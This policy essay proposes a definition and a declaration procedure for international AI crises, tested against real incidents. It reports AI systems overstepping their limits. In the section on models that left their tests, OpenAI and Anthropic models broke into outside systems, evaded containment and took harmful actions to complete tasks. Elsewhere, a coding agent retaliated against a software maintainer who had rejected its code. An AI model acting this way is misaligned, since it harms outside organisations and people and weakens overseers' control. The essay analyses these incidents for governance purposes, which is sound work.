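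By Tuesday the 17th, several politicians found the number of outages suspicious in itself. Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if they weren't connected. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that the monitoring service Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but had recorded only three major outages in the past 30 days, when five is typical. A cluster like this is a reason to look for a shared supplier or update, but it is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

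The next day, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told a House committee that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes", as The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports. The critic Gary Marcus doubted that anyone had fully investigated them, and he may well have been right at the time, since the FAA was still examining its routers.

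Officials should be wary of treating public suspicion as evidence, because some of it may have come from bots. Sabin reports that PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media, attributed roughly 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories about the outages to suspected bots. A fabricated statement from Chase's chief executive also fed speculation about North Korean and Russian hackers. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day of its outage, which is a reason for officials to publish partial answers early, even if they can only say which causes they have ruled out.

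### The but-for problem

The NSA's outage on 17 November had the clearest connection to AI. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to patch them. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

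Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. Without the AI that found the flaws, the NSA's network might have stayed up that day. By this test AI caused the outage, although no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one. The outage arguably also fits the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which includes harm that the use of AI indirectly leads to.

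Incident databases have the same difficulty. Gomez and colleagues report that existing definitions differ on whether AI must be the immediate cause of harm or can be only a contributing factor. Public reports seldom reveal the exact causes, and even a full report can't show what would have happened without the AI. A fraudster who used a chatbot to write convincing emails might have written them by hand and fooled just as many people.

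A but-for test would also include more events every year. Engineers now use AI to write and improve software much faster, and Walker reports that this makes it harder for reviewers to keep up. Before long, AI will have contributed in some way to most software failures.

The test can also miss a real cause. Suppose the processors' fraud model and their cloud provider both fail, and either failure alone would have stopped payments. Payments would have stopped even if the model had worked, so the test doesn't count the model's failure as a cause. It rules out the cloud provider's failure for the same reason.

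For an emergency, it is more useful to ask what responders can do about the AI system now. The first sentence of the clause would then become:

An event has an AI role if there is specific evidence that an AI system may have caused it or may be making it worse, and if acting on that system or obtaining records about it could limit further harm.

The NSA's outage does not meet this version of the clause, because switching off the AI that found the PHP flaws would not have restored the network. The payments failure meets it even if the cloud provider is also at fault, since engineers have to fix both problems. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen can also meet it. The attacker may have finished with the model months before anyone falls ill, but doctors could learn from the account's records what they are treating. An incident database can still list the NSA's outage, because such databases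 exist to help people learn from these connections.

### When governments dispute the cause

The repaired clause lets governments declare a crisis before they agree on its cause, but they may still be unwilling to act together. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that collective decisions break down when people can't agree on what counts as credible evidence or who has the authority to assess it. They cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

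The dispute over the origin and early handling of that virus was one obstacle to cooperation between governments. In April 2020 the United States suspended its funding for the World Health Organization, accusing it of helping to cover up the virus's spread. Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origins, and within weeks China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing. It is hard to say how much the dispute reduced cooperation, since governments also had many other reasons to compete over masks and vaccines.

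Scientists did not need to settle the origin of Covid-19 to fight it. They published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work from it within days. Governments still disagree about where the virus came from. Similarly, in an AI crisis, engineers could agree on which update to withdraw while ministers argue about whether somebody sabotaged it.

Governments can protect the engineers' work by separating technical questions from the question of blame. They could agree in advance that a joint technical team will ask only whether AI is involved, which system it is and how to stop it. Even a government that rejects all blame could then sign a first statement from the team saying, for example, that a certain version of the fraud model is rejecting valid payments and that processors should turn it off.

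Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can take part, as can the operator's home country. An AI investigation could likewise include the affected countries, the developer's home country and the country hosting the servers.

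Blame can easily distort an investigation if the two aren't kept separate. After the ground stop, the suspect routers went to a laboratory belonging to L3Harris, the upgrade's contractor, where FAA staff examined them and the FBI offered support. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the FAA's administrator later told Congress a technician had forced the installation through despite a flawed fibre-optic line, hours after L3Harris had issued a statement blaming an incompatibility between two types of router. Both agreed that a flood of messages had overwhelmed the network, which was what engineers most needed to know.

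The aviation model is too slow to use unchanged. Aviation investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days, but when an AI system is still failing, responders need an answer within hours. Companies will also hesitate to hand over logs that could be used in a lawsuit. Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside an investigation, and an AI agreement would need to protect developers' records in a similar way.

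A hostile government can reject even a careful investigation. When a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in July 2014, the Dutch Safety Board led the accident investigation and prosecutors ran a separate criminal one. In October 2015, the board identified the type of missile without saying who had fired it. Russia still disputed the findings, but the other governments had an agreed account of what had happened, seven years before a Dutch court convicted anyone.

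## Combining the clauses and testing them on real events

The three clauses now have workable wording, but drafters still have to decide how many an event must meet. They could require all three, as the draft does, or any two. They could also require cross-border reach and speed, and accept credible suspicion of an AI role as enough to meet the third clause.

### Three ways to join the clauses

Requiring all three clauses excludes an attack that a hostile government openly claims, because its attribution is not uncertain. Requiring any two would include that attack, which still crosses borders and moves fast, but would also include events that don't need an emergency response. The faulty diagnostic model would qualify if it misread scans in two countries and nobody knew why, even though the health ministries would have time to investigate. An anonymous AI-generated rumour that empties one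 town's petrol stations in an afternoon would also qualify, although no foreign government could help.

Meeting two of the tests in DORA or the International Health Regulations leads only to a report, which is a small burden if it turns out to be unnecessary. Emergency measures are a much larger burden.

The third option gives the conditions different roles. Diplomats can use their usual methods when an event crosses borders slowly, and other governments have little to do when an event moves fast but stays inside one country. An unknown cause makes either kind of event harder to manage, but it isn't by itself a reason to involve other governments.

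To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose an officer sees a thousand routine events a year and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking that any given condition is met. Requiring all three conditions would produce one false crisis a year, and accepting any two would produce 28. The third option would produce five if the officer suspects AI in half the cases.

The stricter rules also miss more real crises. If the officer has an 80 percent chance of recognising each condition in a real crisis, requiring all three catches 51 percent of crises at first look, while any two catches 90 percent. The third option catches 61 percent, if the officer correctly suspects AI 95 percent of the time. (All these figures treat the officer's mistakes as independent, which is generous, since one bad report can spoil every judgement at once.)

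An officer who misses a crisis at first can still catch it by looking again an hour later. Still, the numbers are a reason to have two levels. Any two conditions could be enough for a warning to other governments, while a crisis would need cross-border reach, speed and suspected AI involvement.

### A floor for harm

The hoax about a film star showed that an event can be fast, international and baffling without being important. Gomez and colleagues describe a real case from February 2026, in which an AI coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its code, then published a blog post accusing the maintainer of bias. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. The incident was unpleasant for the maintainer, but it didn't need a minister's urgent attention.

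The cross-border and speed clauses already say "significant harm", so a severity floor only has to define those words. It should use quantities that an officer can estimate within hours, and it should work for small and poor countries as well as large and rich ones. California's figures do neither very well. A possible floor would count harm as significant if, within one country, it amounts to any of the following:

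- ten deaths or serious injuries;
- the loss of an essential service, such as payments, power or hospital care, for at least six hours, to 1 percent of the population or 500,000 people, whichever is fewer;
- financial losses of 0.1 percent of a year's GDP;
- serious violations of the rights of 1,000 people.

In Portugal, which has between ten and eleven million people, a payments failure would reach the floor if it left a little over 100,000 people unable to make payments for six hours. In Kenya and South Korea, the fixed figure of 500,000 would apply, because 1 percent of each country's population is slightly more than that. Officers could decide before the six hours had passed, because both clauses cover likely harm as well as harm already done.

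These numbers are a judgement, and drafters could reasonably halve or double them. They might also want to lower the rights figure, perhaps to 100, when the victims are children. Gomez and colleagues found that no existing escalation framework adjusts severity for vulnerable victims, although child protection law does.

### The revised definition

With the floor in place, the full definition reads:

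An AI crisis is an event that meets three conditions:

- It has caused or may cause significant harm in two or more countries, or in one country that cannot contain it without a foreign government's help.
- It is likely to do further significant harm in an affected country within the next seven days, before that country's government, acting alone and within its own powers, could prevent it.
- There is specific evidence that an AI system may have caused it or may be making it worse, and acting on that system or obtaining records about it could limit further harm.

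An event can qualify even if no one has identified the system, its operator or the person responsible. If a harm was already occurring, only an increase above its usual level counts.

The hostile government's AI-driven attack now qualifies even after the government claims responsibility, as long as the attack is still doing damage that responders could limit. The last sentence of the definition excludes harms that continue at about the same rate each week, such as phone scams that use cloned voices.

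### An alternative in eight steps

Gomez and colleagues have developed the most detailed alternative. It is a flowchart rather than a definition, and an assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor? If not, the assessor discards the incident. The assessor also records high, medium or low confidence in the answer.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, but this proposal excludes no field.
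3. Has one of a few especially dangerous events occurred, such as a developer losing control of a system? If so, the assessor escalates at once.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor groups it with related incidents from the past 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on what they have in common.
5. Has harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale? If so, the assessor escalates.
6. Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread, require international coordination? If so, the assessor escalates.
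7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, the assessor escalates.
8. Was this a near miss that could happen again in other developers' systems or other countries? If so, the assessor sends an alert. If not, the assessor discards the incident.

The team started with 27 candidate dimensions and kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent in other frameworks and could be assessed with the information realistically available. Cross-border spread became a criterion because health, cybersecurity and finance all use it as an independent reason to escalate. The team folded speed into that criterion because it considered speed relevant to how urgent an incident is, but not to whether governments should escalate it.

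The team made attribution a confidence level attached to the opening question, which it found simpler to use than a separate test. It dropped intent because assessors can rarely establish it early and because the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Both decisions fit well with the repaired attribution clause.

The treatment of speed is less convincing. Criterion 6 covers whether harm is still spreading and whether containing it requires action abroad, but not how soon anyone has to act. That may be fine if escalation means a meeting next week, but if it means emergency powers, officials need to know whether they have hours or months.

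The severity criterion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which treats a severe incident as a domestic matter if one country can handle it. The flowchart escalates level 4 harm even if it stays in one country. It would escalate the power grid failure that freezes ten thousand people, but that failure would not meet the revised definition if one country could stop it alone. Readers who found it absurd to exclude such a case may prefer the flowchart.

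Criterion 7 has a method worth borrowing for judging how permanent a harm is. The assessor asks whether anyone can stop the harm, whether the responsible actor can regain control of the system, whether engineers can restore its earlier state, and whether society can recover. For each question, *D* is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. The same incident can have a *D* near 0 for stopping the harm and a *D* of 1 for regaining control.

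Nobody knows these values on the first day, so the assessor uses the highest ones that the early evidence allows and revises them later. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent, keeping options open until better information arrives has a value of its own. Officers applying the revised definition could read "may cause" in the same way, but they would have to stick to what the evidence supports, because it is possible to imagine almost any fault in a popular model leading to catastrophe.

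### What happened in the test

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten documented incidents. Five escalated, two led to alerts, and the team discarded three.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok deepfakes | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Cross-border spread and permanent harm |
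| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severity |
| Related campaign to plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Severity |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent's attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Could be severe if repeated at scale |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI role unconfirmed |
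| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in Canada after OpenAI flagged the attacker's chats | Discard | AI not part of the cause |

The criteria worked best for distinct, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify. They worked less well for the Russian influence campaign, because intelligence analysts and journalists sometimes connected incidents months or years after they happened. By then the time windows for grouping the incidents had closed, and the framework has no way to reopen them.

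The paper acknowledges that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might make different judgement calls. It proposes repeating the exercise with policymakers and developers. The sample also includes incidents chosen to probe difficult cases, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of AI incidents would escalate in practice.

The paper's own use of the criteria shows how much room they leave for judgement. Its results give the Grok deepfakes a combined severity of 3, while its discussion puts them at 4 to 5. It also excludes the Israeli targeting systems because of their military use, even though the second criterion, as written, excludes no field. A tired duty officer could apply the criteria just as inconsistently.

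### The ricin plot

In November 2025, Indian authorities made arrests in Gujarat over an alleged ricin plot. They seized chemicals for making the poison, along with evidence that someone had scouted targets. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at the first criterion because no public evidence showed that the doctor had used AI.

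A variant in which an AI system had definitely helped with production escalated immediately. The same plot can therefore receive the lowest or the highest outcome, depending on chat records that only Indian investigators and OpenAI could check.

Discarding the case seems wrong even under the framework's own rules, under which assessors provisionally keep an incident when the evidence is incomplete and their confidence is low. The paper raises the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status for such cases, which would be an improvement.

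The plot doesn't meet the revised definition either, because there was no specific evidence of an AI role and the arrests had made further harm in the coming week unlikely. An emergency definition should exclude it, but if a chatbot did help the doctor, it might be helping somebody in another country too. A hold would let India ask the developer to preserve its records and check them, without shutting anything down. Since this would disrupt so little, a hold could last for weeks without the daily renewal that emergency measures need.

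### Harms that never stop

A standing condition is a continuing harm spread over many people, with no clear beginning or end. The main example in the test is psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Researchers who analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations found severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and milder potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

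People use these products all over the world, so this harm meets the cross-border criterion every day. Gomez and colleagues point out that escalating it permanently would soon make escalation meaningless, but that if it were ignored, nobody would be watching for it to get worse.

A speed clause doesn't solve this on its own. An official in a large country could argue that chatbots will contribute to ten deaths or serious injuries in the next week and that no government could prevent them in time. Because the official could make the same argument in any week, the crisis would never end.

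Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how financial firms handle fraud. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month, and they escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. The revised definition similarly counts only an increase above the usual level. If the share of ChatGPT users showing those risk factors rose from 0.07 to 0.1 percent in the week after an update, more than 200,000 extra people would be affected. That wouldn't prove the floor had been reached, because risk factors aren't injuries, but officials would have a good reason to call OpenAI.

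The usual level is hard to choose. OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things and use different terms, so for now each company in effect sets its own baseline. A moving baseline can also hide a slow deterioration. If officials compare each month only with the one before, a harm that grows by 2 percent a month will never stand out, yet it will double in about three years. A fixed baseline that officials review every few years would avoid this.

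A baseline can also make the existing harm look acceptable. Half a million people a week is a lot, and health and consumer regulators should try to reduce that number, but they can work on it for years.

### Five events

The table applies the revised definition to recent events. It lists harm separately from the other conditions to show which one decides the result.

| Event | Significant harm | Crosses borders | Too fast for one government | AI role | AI crisis? |
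|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Not shown | Yes | Yes, until Anthropic disrupted it | Yes | Probably not |
| Grok deepfakes, January 2026 | Probably | Yes | Yes, in most countries | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI models inside Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not shown | Unsettled | Over before disclosure | Yes | No |
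| Claude models in outside systems, found July and August 2026 | No | Unsettled | Over when found | Yes | No |

The speed column was the hardest to fill in because it depends on what each government could do alone, and nobody keeps a record of that. For disease, countries report to the World Health Organization every year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar self-assessment for AI incidents, which would make the speed clause much easier to apply.

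The CrowdStrike outage meets every condition except AI involvement. The company advertises its security software as powered by AI, but that isn't specific evidence that AI caused the fault. Excluding the outage seems right, since AI regulators had nothing to contribute. Even if an AI agent had written the faulty update, the outage would have counted as an AI crisis only briefly, because CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes and the remaining work was repairing computers that had already crashed.

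The espionage campaign is a harder case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company identified and disrupted it. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude against roughly thirty targets around the world and broke into a few of them.

Gomez and colleagues escalated this case because they rated the compromise of critical infrastructure in several countries at level 4. No public account shows deaths, lost services or financial losses that would reach the floor in the revised definition. The result would change if responders had evidence that the intruders could also shut off power or hospital care, because a threatened loss of either is enough to reach the floor.

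Officials would have had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic developed the model, detected and investigated the attack, and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify the main claims. A definition can't fix that, but officials should know that an answer of "probably not" may rest on one company's account.

The Grok deepfakes probably qualify as an AI crisis. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour. Nearly a tenth of the material that researchers at AI Forensics recovered depicted minors in sexual activities.

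At the peak rate, Grok would produce about 67 images an hour of people from a country with 1 percent of the victims. If each image showed a different person, the total would reach 1,000 people in 15 hours. If each victim appeared in ten images, it would take a little over six days, still within the definition's seven-day limit. The country's government could block Grok at home, but people abroad could go on making images of its citizens.

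This is a less obvious example than an attack on the payment system, but regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened separate investigations into the same product feature, and a joint demand in the first days might have worked better. The case is borderline because the company could have ended the emergency in an afternoon by turning the feature off. Any deepfakes that people still made at a lower, steady rate would count as a standing condition.

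### Models that left their tests

In the 2026 cases, AI models taking cybersecurity tests got into real outside systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that the agent was its own. During those five days, officials would have been able to answer the first attribution question but not the other two.

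Hugging Face had already contained the attack before it became public, and nothing published so far shows harm that meets the floor. The event's reach is less clear. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes that OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first reported. In December, the European Commission still wanted to know whether the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had affected organisations in the EU, according to Sina's *欧盟拟就AI智能体逃逸事件正式调查Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026).

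Disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began this review on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. In one incident, software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In another, which Anthropic considered the most serious, models reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

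In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An officer who classified the events at the end of July would have counted three incidents instead of four and thought they began in April.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access after it had told them they had none. In September, it concluded that the models had also been misaligned, because they had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models. METR, an independent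 organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating.

The revised definition still applies after this change, because it depends on whether an AI system may have caused the event, not on why. But the new explanation affects who should be warned. If the only fault was a misconfigured test, the tester can fix it, but if the model behaves recklessly, everyone who tests it needs to know. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which one of the same models took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

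None of the test cases counts as a crisis under the revised definition. That seems right, because there was little left to stop by the time anyone outside the companies could have acted. Governments would still be wrong to do nothing. The eight-step framework predates these events, but applying it would probably lead to an alert, since the next model to leave a test could do far more damage and other developers run similar tests.

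The existing legal route has been slow. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating both companies and that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal probes could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Such an investigation can punish a company, but nearly five months is a long time for a country to wait to learn whether an incident reached it.

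### Acting before harm

The definition's most serious gap is that it misses danger that hasn't yet turned into harm. Suppose someone steals the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons. Nobody can say that harm is likely within seven days, so the theft fails the speed condition. If a weapon appears a year later, copies of the model may have spread widely by then.

Pre-harm triggers, which are listed types of event that governments escalate at once, would deal with this. Gomez and colleagues propose three:

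- An AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- A developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down a system.

Acting without confirmed harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The International Health Regulations set a precedent with a short list of diseases, such as smallpox, for which a country must report even a single case.

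The triggers would also cover the ricin plot, if investigators confirmed that AI had helped, and a superintelligent system that escaped but did nothing harmful in its first week. A trigger should lead governments to call each other immediately, but not automatically to declare a crisis, because the evidence may be thin and emergency powers require more than the possibility of one.

The triggers are less useful for the events in the table. The espionage campaign doesn't meet any of them, since Anthropic kept control of its model throughout. For the test cases, the wording of the third trigger matters. OpenAI's models bypassed their containment, so they arguably evaded their developer's control, which is how another part of the same paper describes the trigger. But OpenAI may have been able to shut them down at any time, in which case they would not meet the stricter wording above. Anthropic's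 models hadn't broken out of anything, and the company could presumably have stopped them if it had been watching.

A fourth trigger would resolve this by covering cases where a developer learns that a model it is testing has entered outside systems without permission. It should lead only to an alert, because most such cases will do little damage. Limiting the trigger to developers' tests keeps the number of alerts manageable, since covering every break-in by an AI agent would soon bring in a large amount of ordinary crime.

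A trigger works only if somebody knows about the event and reports it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that outsiders could not see. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them, which is a strong argument for making these reports compulsory. But a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Under the fourth trigger, Anthropic would have had to alert governments on 24 July about incidents dating back to April, and governments would have heard about the January incident in August.

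## Deciding who declares a crisis and what follows

A definition has no effect until someone has the authority to apply it. Suppose an officer in Nairobi decides that the payments failure meets all three conditions. Unless governments have agreed what happens next, the officer can only email Seoul and hope for a response. A declaration, the formal decision that an event meets the definition, should trigger measures that other governments have already accepted.

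### Four candidates

Truby would put a global coordinator inside the UN and isn't asking for a new agency. Technical experts, law enforcement and disaster specialists would support the coordinator. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, so Kenya would get the same warning as Japan, and rival alliances would have less reason to build separate systems.

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any international institution is ready to manage a global AI crisis. The UN lacks the speed and technical capacity, and it generally can't override a government on technology. That is a strong argument against letting a UN official shut down a model, but a weaker one against letting the official convene an emergency call. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which it could use without a new treaty.

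According to the Centre for International Law, Truby asks in a second op-ed how people might negotiate with an escaped superintelligence and who could legitimately speak for humanity. A UN official probably has a better claim to that role than any president or chief executive.

National governments already hold most of the legal power. They can order a bank to switch systems or send police to a data centre. An affected government also knows best what it can do alone, which the speed clause depends on. Truby wants every country to name an AI emergency contact who is available around the clock. But governments have their own interests. One that has funded a national AI company may deny that anything is wrong, and one that dislikes a foreign company may call its minor faults crises.

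Even honest governments would raise false alarms. If each of 190 governments had a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly declaring a crisis, there would be about two false declarations a year, and an 85 percent chance of at least one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When any government can act alone, the most alarmed one decides for everyone. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because a single reluctant government could block a declaration.

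AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, are best placed to judge whether an AI system is involved. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give them formal crisis mandates and the money to carry them out. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading developers, so they could also supply cross-border rapid-response teams. But most countries have no such institute, and a developer may share less with testers who can declare an emergency over its product. Their expertise also doesn't help them judge whether a country, Kenya for example, can cope alone.

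AI companies have the data and can act fastest, since a developer can withdraw an update in minutes without asking anyone. But a developer shouldn't decide whether there is a crisis, because it could lose customers by declaring one and can't see what is failing at its competitors. Its main duties should be to report and to answer questions. The EU's code of practice removes one reason for developers to keep quiet. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that under the code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

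### How WHO declares an emergency

At the World Health Organization, one person, the director-general, decides whether an outbreak is an international health emergency. The steps below include what happened with COVID-19.

1. A country notifies WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may qualify. WHO can also follow up reports it finds itself. On 31 December 2019, its staff in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan government website. WHO asked China for details the next day and received them on 3 January.
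2. The director-general consults the affected country and convenes a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided, so the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, held off.
3. The affected country presents its views, the committee gives advice, and the director-general decides. The committee met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared an emergency that day. There were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.
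4. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed. Countries don't have to follow them.
5. The committee keeps reviewing the situation and advises when to stop. Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023, more than three years after declaring it.

Having one decision-maker prevents deadlock. In July 2022, Tedros declared an emergency over mpox even though committee members opposed it nine to six.

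The procedure is too slow for most AI events. Thirty days passed between the Wuhan notice and the declaration, and even the eight days between the committee's first meeting and the declaration would be far too long for a fault that doubles every 20 minutes.

The declaration also prompted less action than it should have. An independent panel that reviewed the response found in 2021 that most countries spent February 2020 waiting to see what would happen. Many acted only after Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal effect under the rules at the time. If an AI declaration has no agreed measures attached, governments may not act on it.

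### How China grades its response

China's system relies less on a single declaration and more on severity levels. The guide that the standards committee TC260 issued for generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels. Zhang and colleagues describe its four phases, which come from China's Emergency Response Law:

- **Prevention and preparedness.** The company that runs the service prepares before anything goes wrong.
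- **Monitoring and early warning.** The company watches for trouble continuously, ideally with automated tools that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time.
- **Response and rescue.** The company acts quickly on an emergency it has identified.
- **Recovery and reconstruction.** The company assesses how well it responded.

Severity matters most in the response phase. Under China's general emergency rules, officials who agree on an event's severity level also know who should lead. A county normally handles an ordinary event, a city handles a larger one, and a province takes charge at the two highest levels.

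In China, when an event affects two counties, the government above both takes over. This solves the cross-border problem within China, but there is no government above separate countries such as Portugal and Kenya.

Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes. They recommend that developers commit in advance to specific precautions for when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. This would strengthen the first two phases, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes. A crisis declaration, like a fire escape, is for use once an emergency has begun.

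### Sharing the job

The four candidates could divide the work:

1. Any affected government can issue a provisional declaration. It lasts 48 hours and triggers only cheap measures, such as notifying other countries and preserving logs.
2. Within six hours, experts from several countries' AI institutes advise on whether there is specific evidence of an AI role. Companies have to answer their questions.
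3. The UN coordinator confirms or rejects the declaration. If confirmed, it lasts seven days from that point, and the coordinator can recommend heavier measures.
4. National governments order those measures under their own laws.

If the experts and the coordinator caught nine out of ten mistaken declarations, false crises would fall from two a year to about one every five years. The rejected declarations would still take some time and cause some worry.

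The six-hour figure is a judgement, and it is too slow for the hypothetical fault that reached 100,000 systems in 4.4 hours. Governments must therefore stay free to use their own powers immediately. Canada, for example, shouldn't need anyone's permission to order a Canadian developer to withdraw an update.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up part of such an arrangement, a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government text that still refers to "AI incidents".

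The missing threshold matters more than the disagreement over the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it, what counted as reportable or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The EconoTimes article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

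Leaders might have very little time to avoid that mistake. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked.

The crisis definition is too strict for this channel, because a warning might be most useful before anyone can show that harm is likely. A better threshold would be specific evidence that an AI system built or running in one country may be interfering with the other's military or critical infrastructure. The channel should also carry warnings about the triggers that come before harm, such as stolen model weights.

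*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a common model for a crisis channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up in 1987, and the US and Russian centres are meant to be reachable at any hour. In 2013 the two countries extended the link to cyber incidents. The United States used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election, but Russia continued to deny involvement. A channel also needs both sides to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

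Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government appears to have announced a joint exercise for the incident channel. A basic exercise would take little effort, since each side could send the other an invented warning during the night and check who replies.

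The channel covers only two countries, so it would not help Kenya. A broader institution has some support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body.

### What a declaration sets off

Each measure should depend on the clause that gives a reason for it.

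| Measure | Clause that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Notify other governments | Cross-border: harm may reach them, or their help may be necessary |
| Preserve and share records | Attribution: the records could limit further harm |
| Send authenticated public messages | Speed: false alerts spread before agencies can correct them |
| Slow or suspend an AI service | Attribution and speed, plus cross-border if the company is abroad |
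| Run infrastructure manually | Speed: people need the service before engineers can find the cause |

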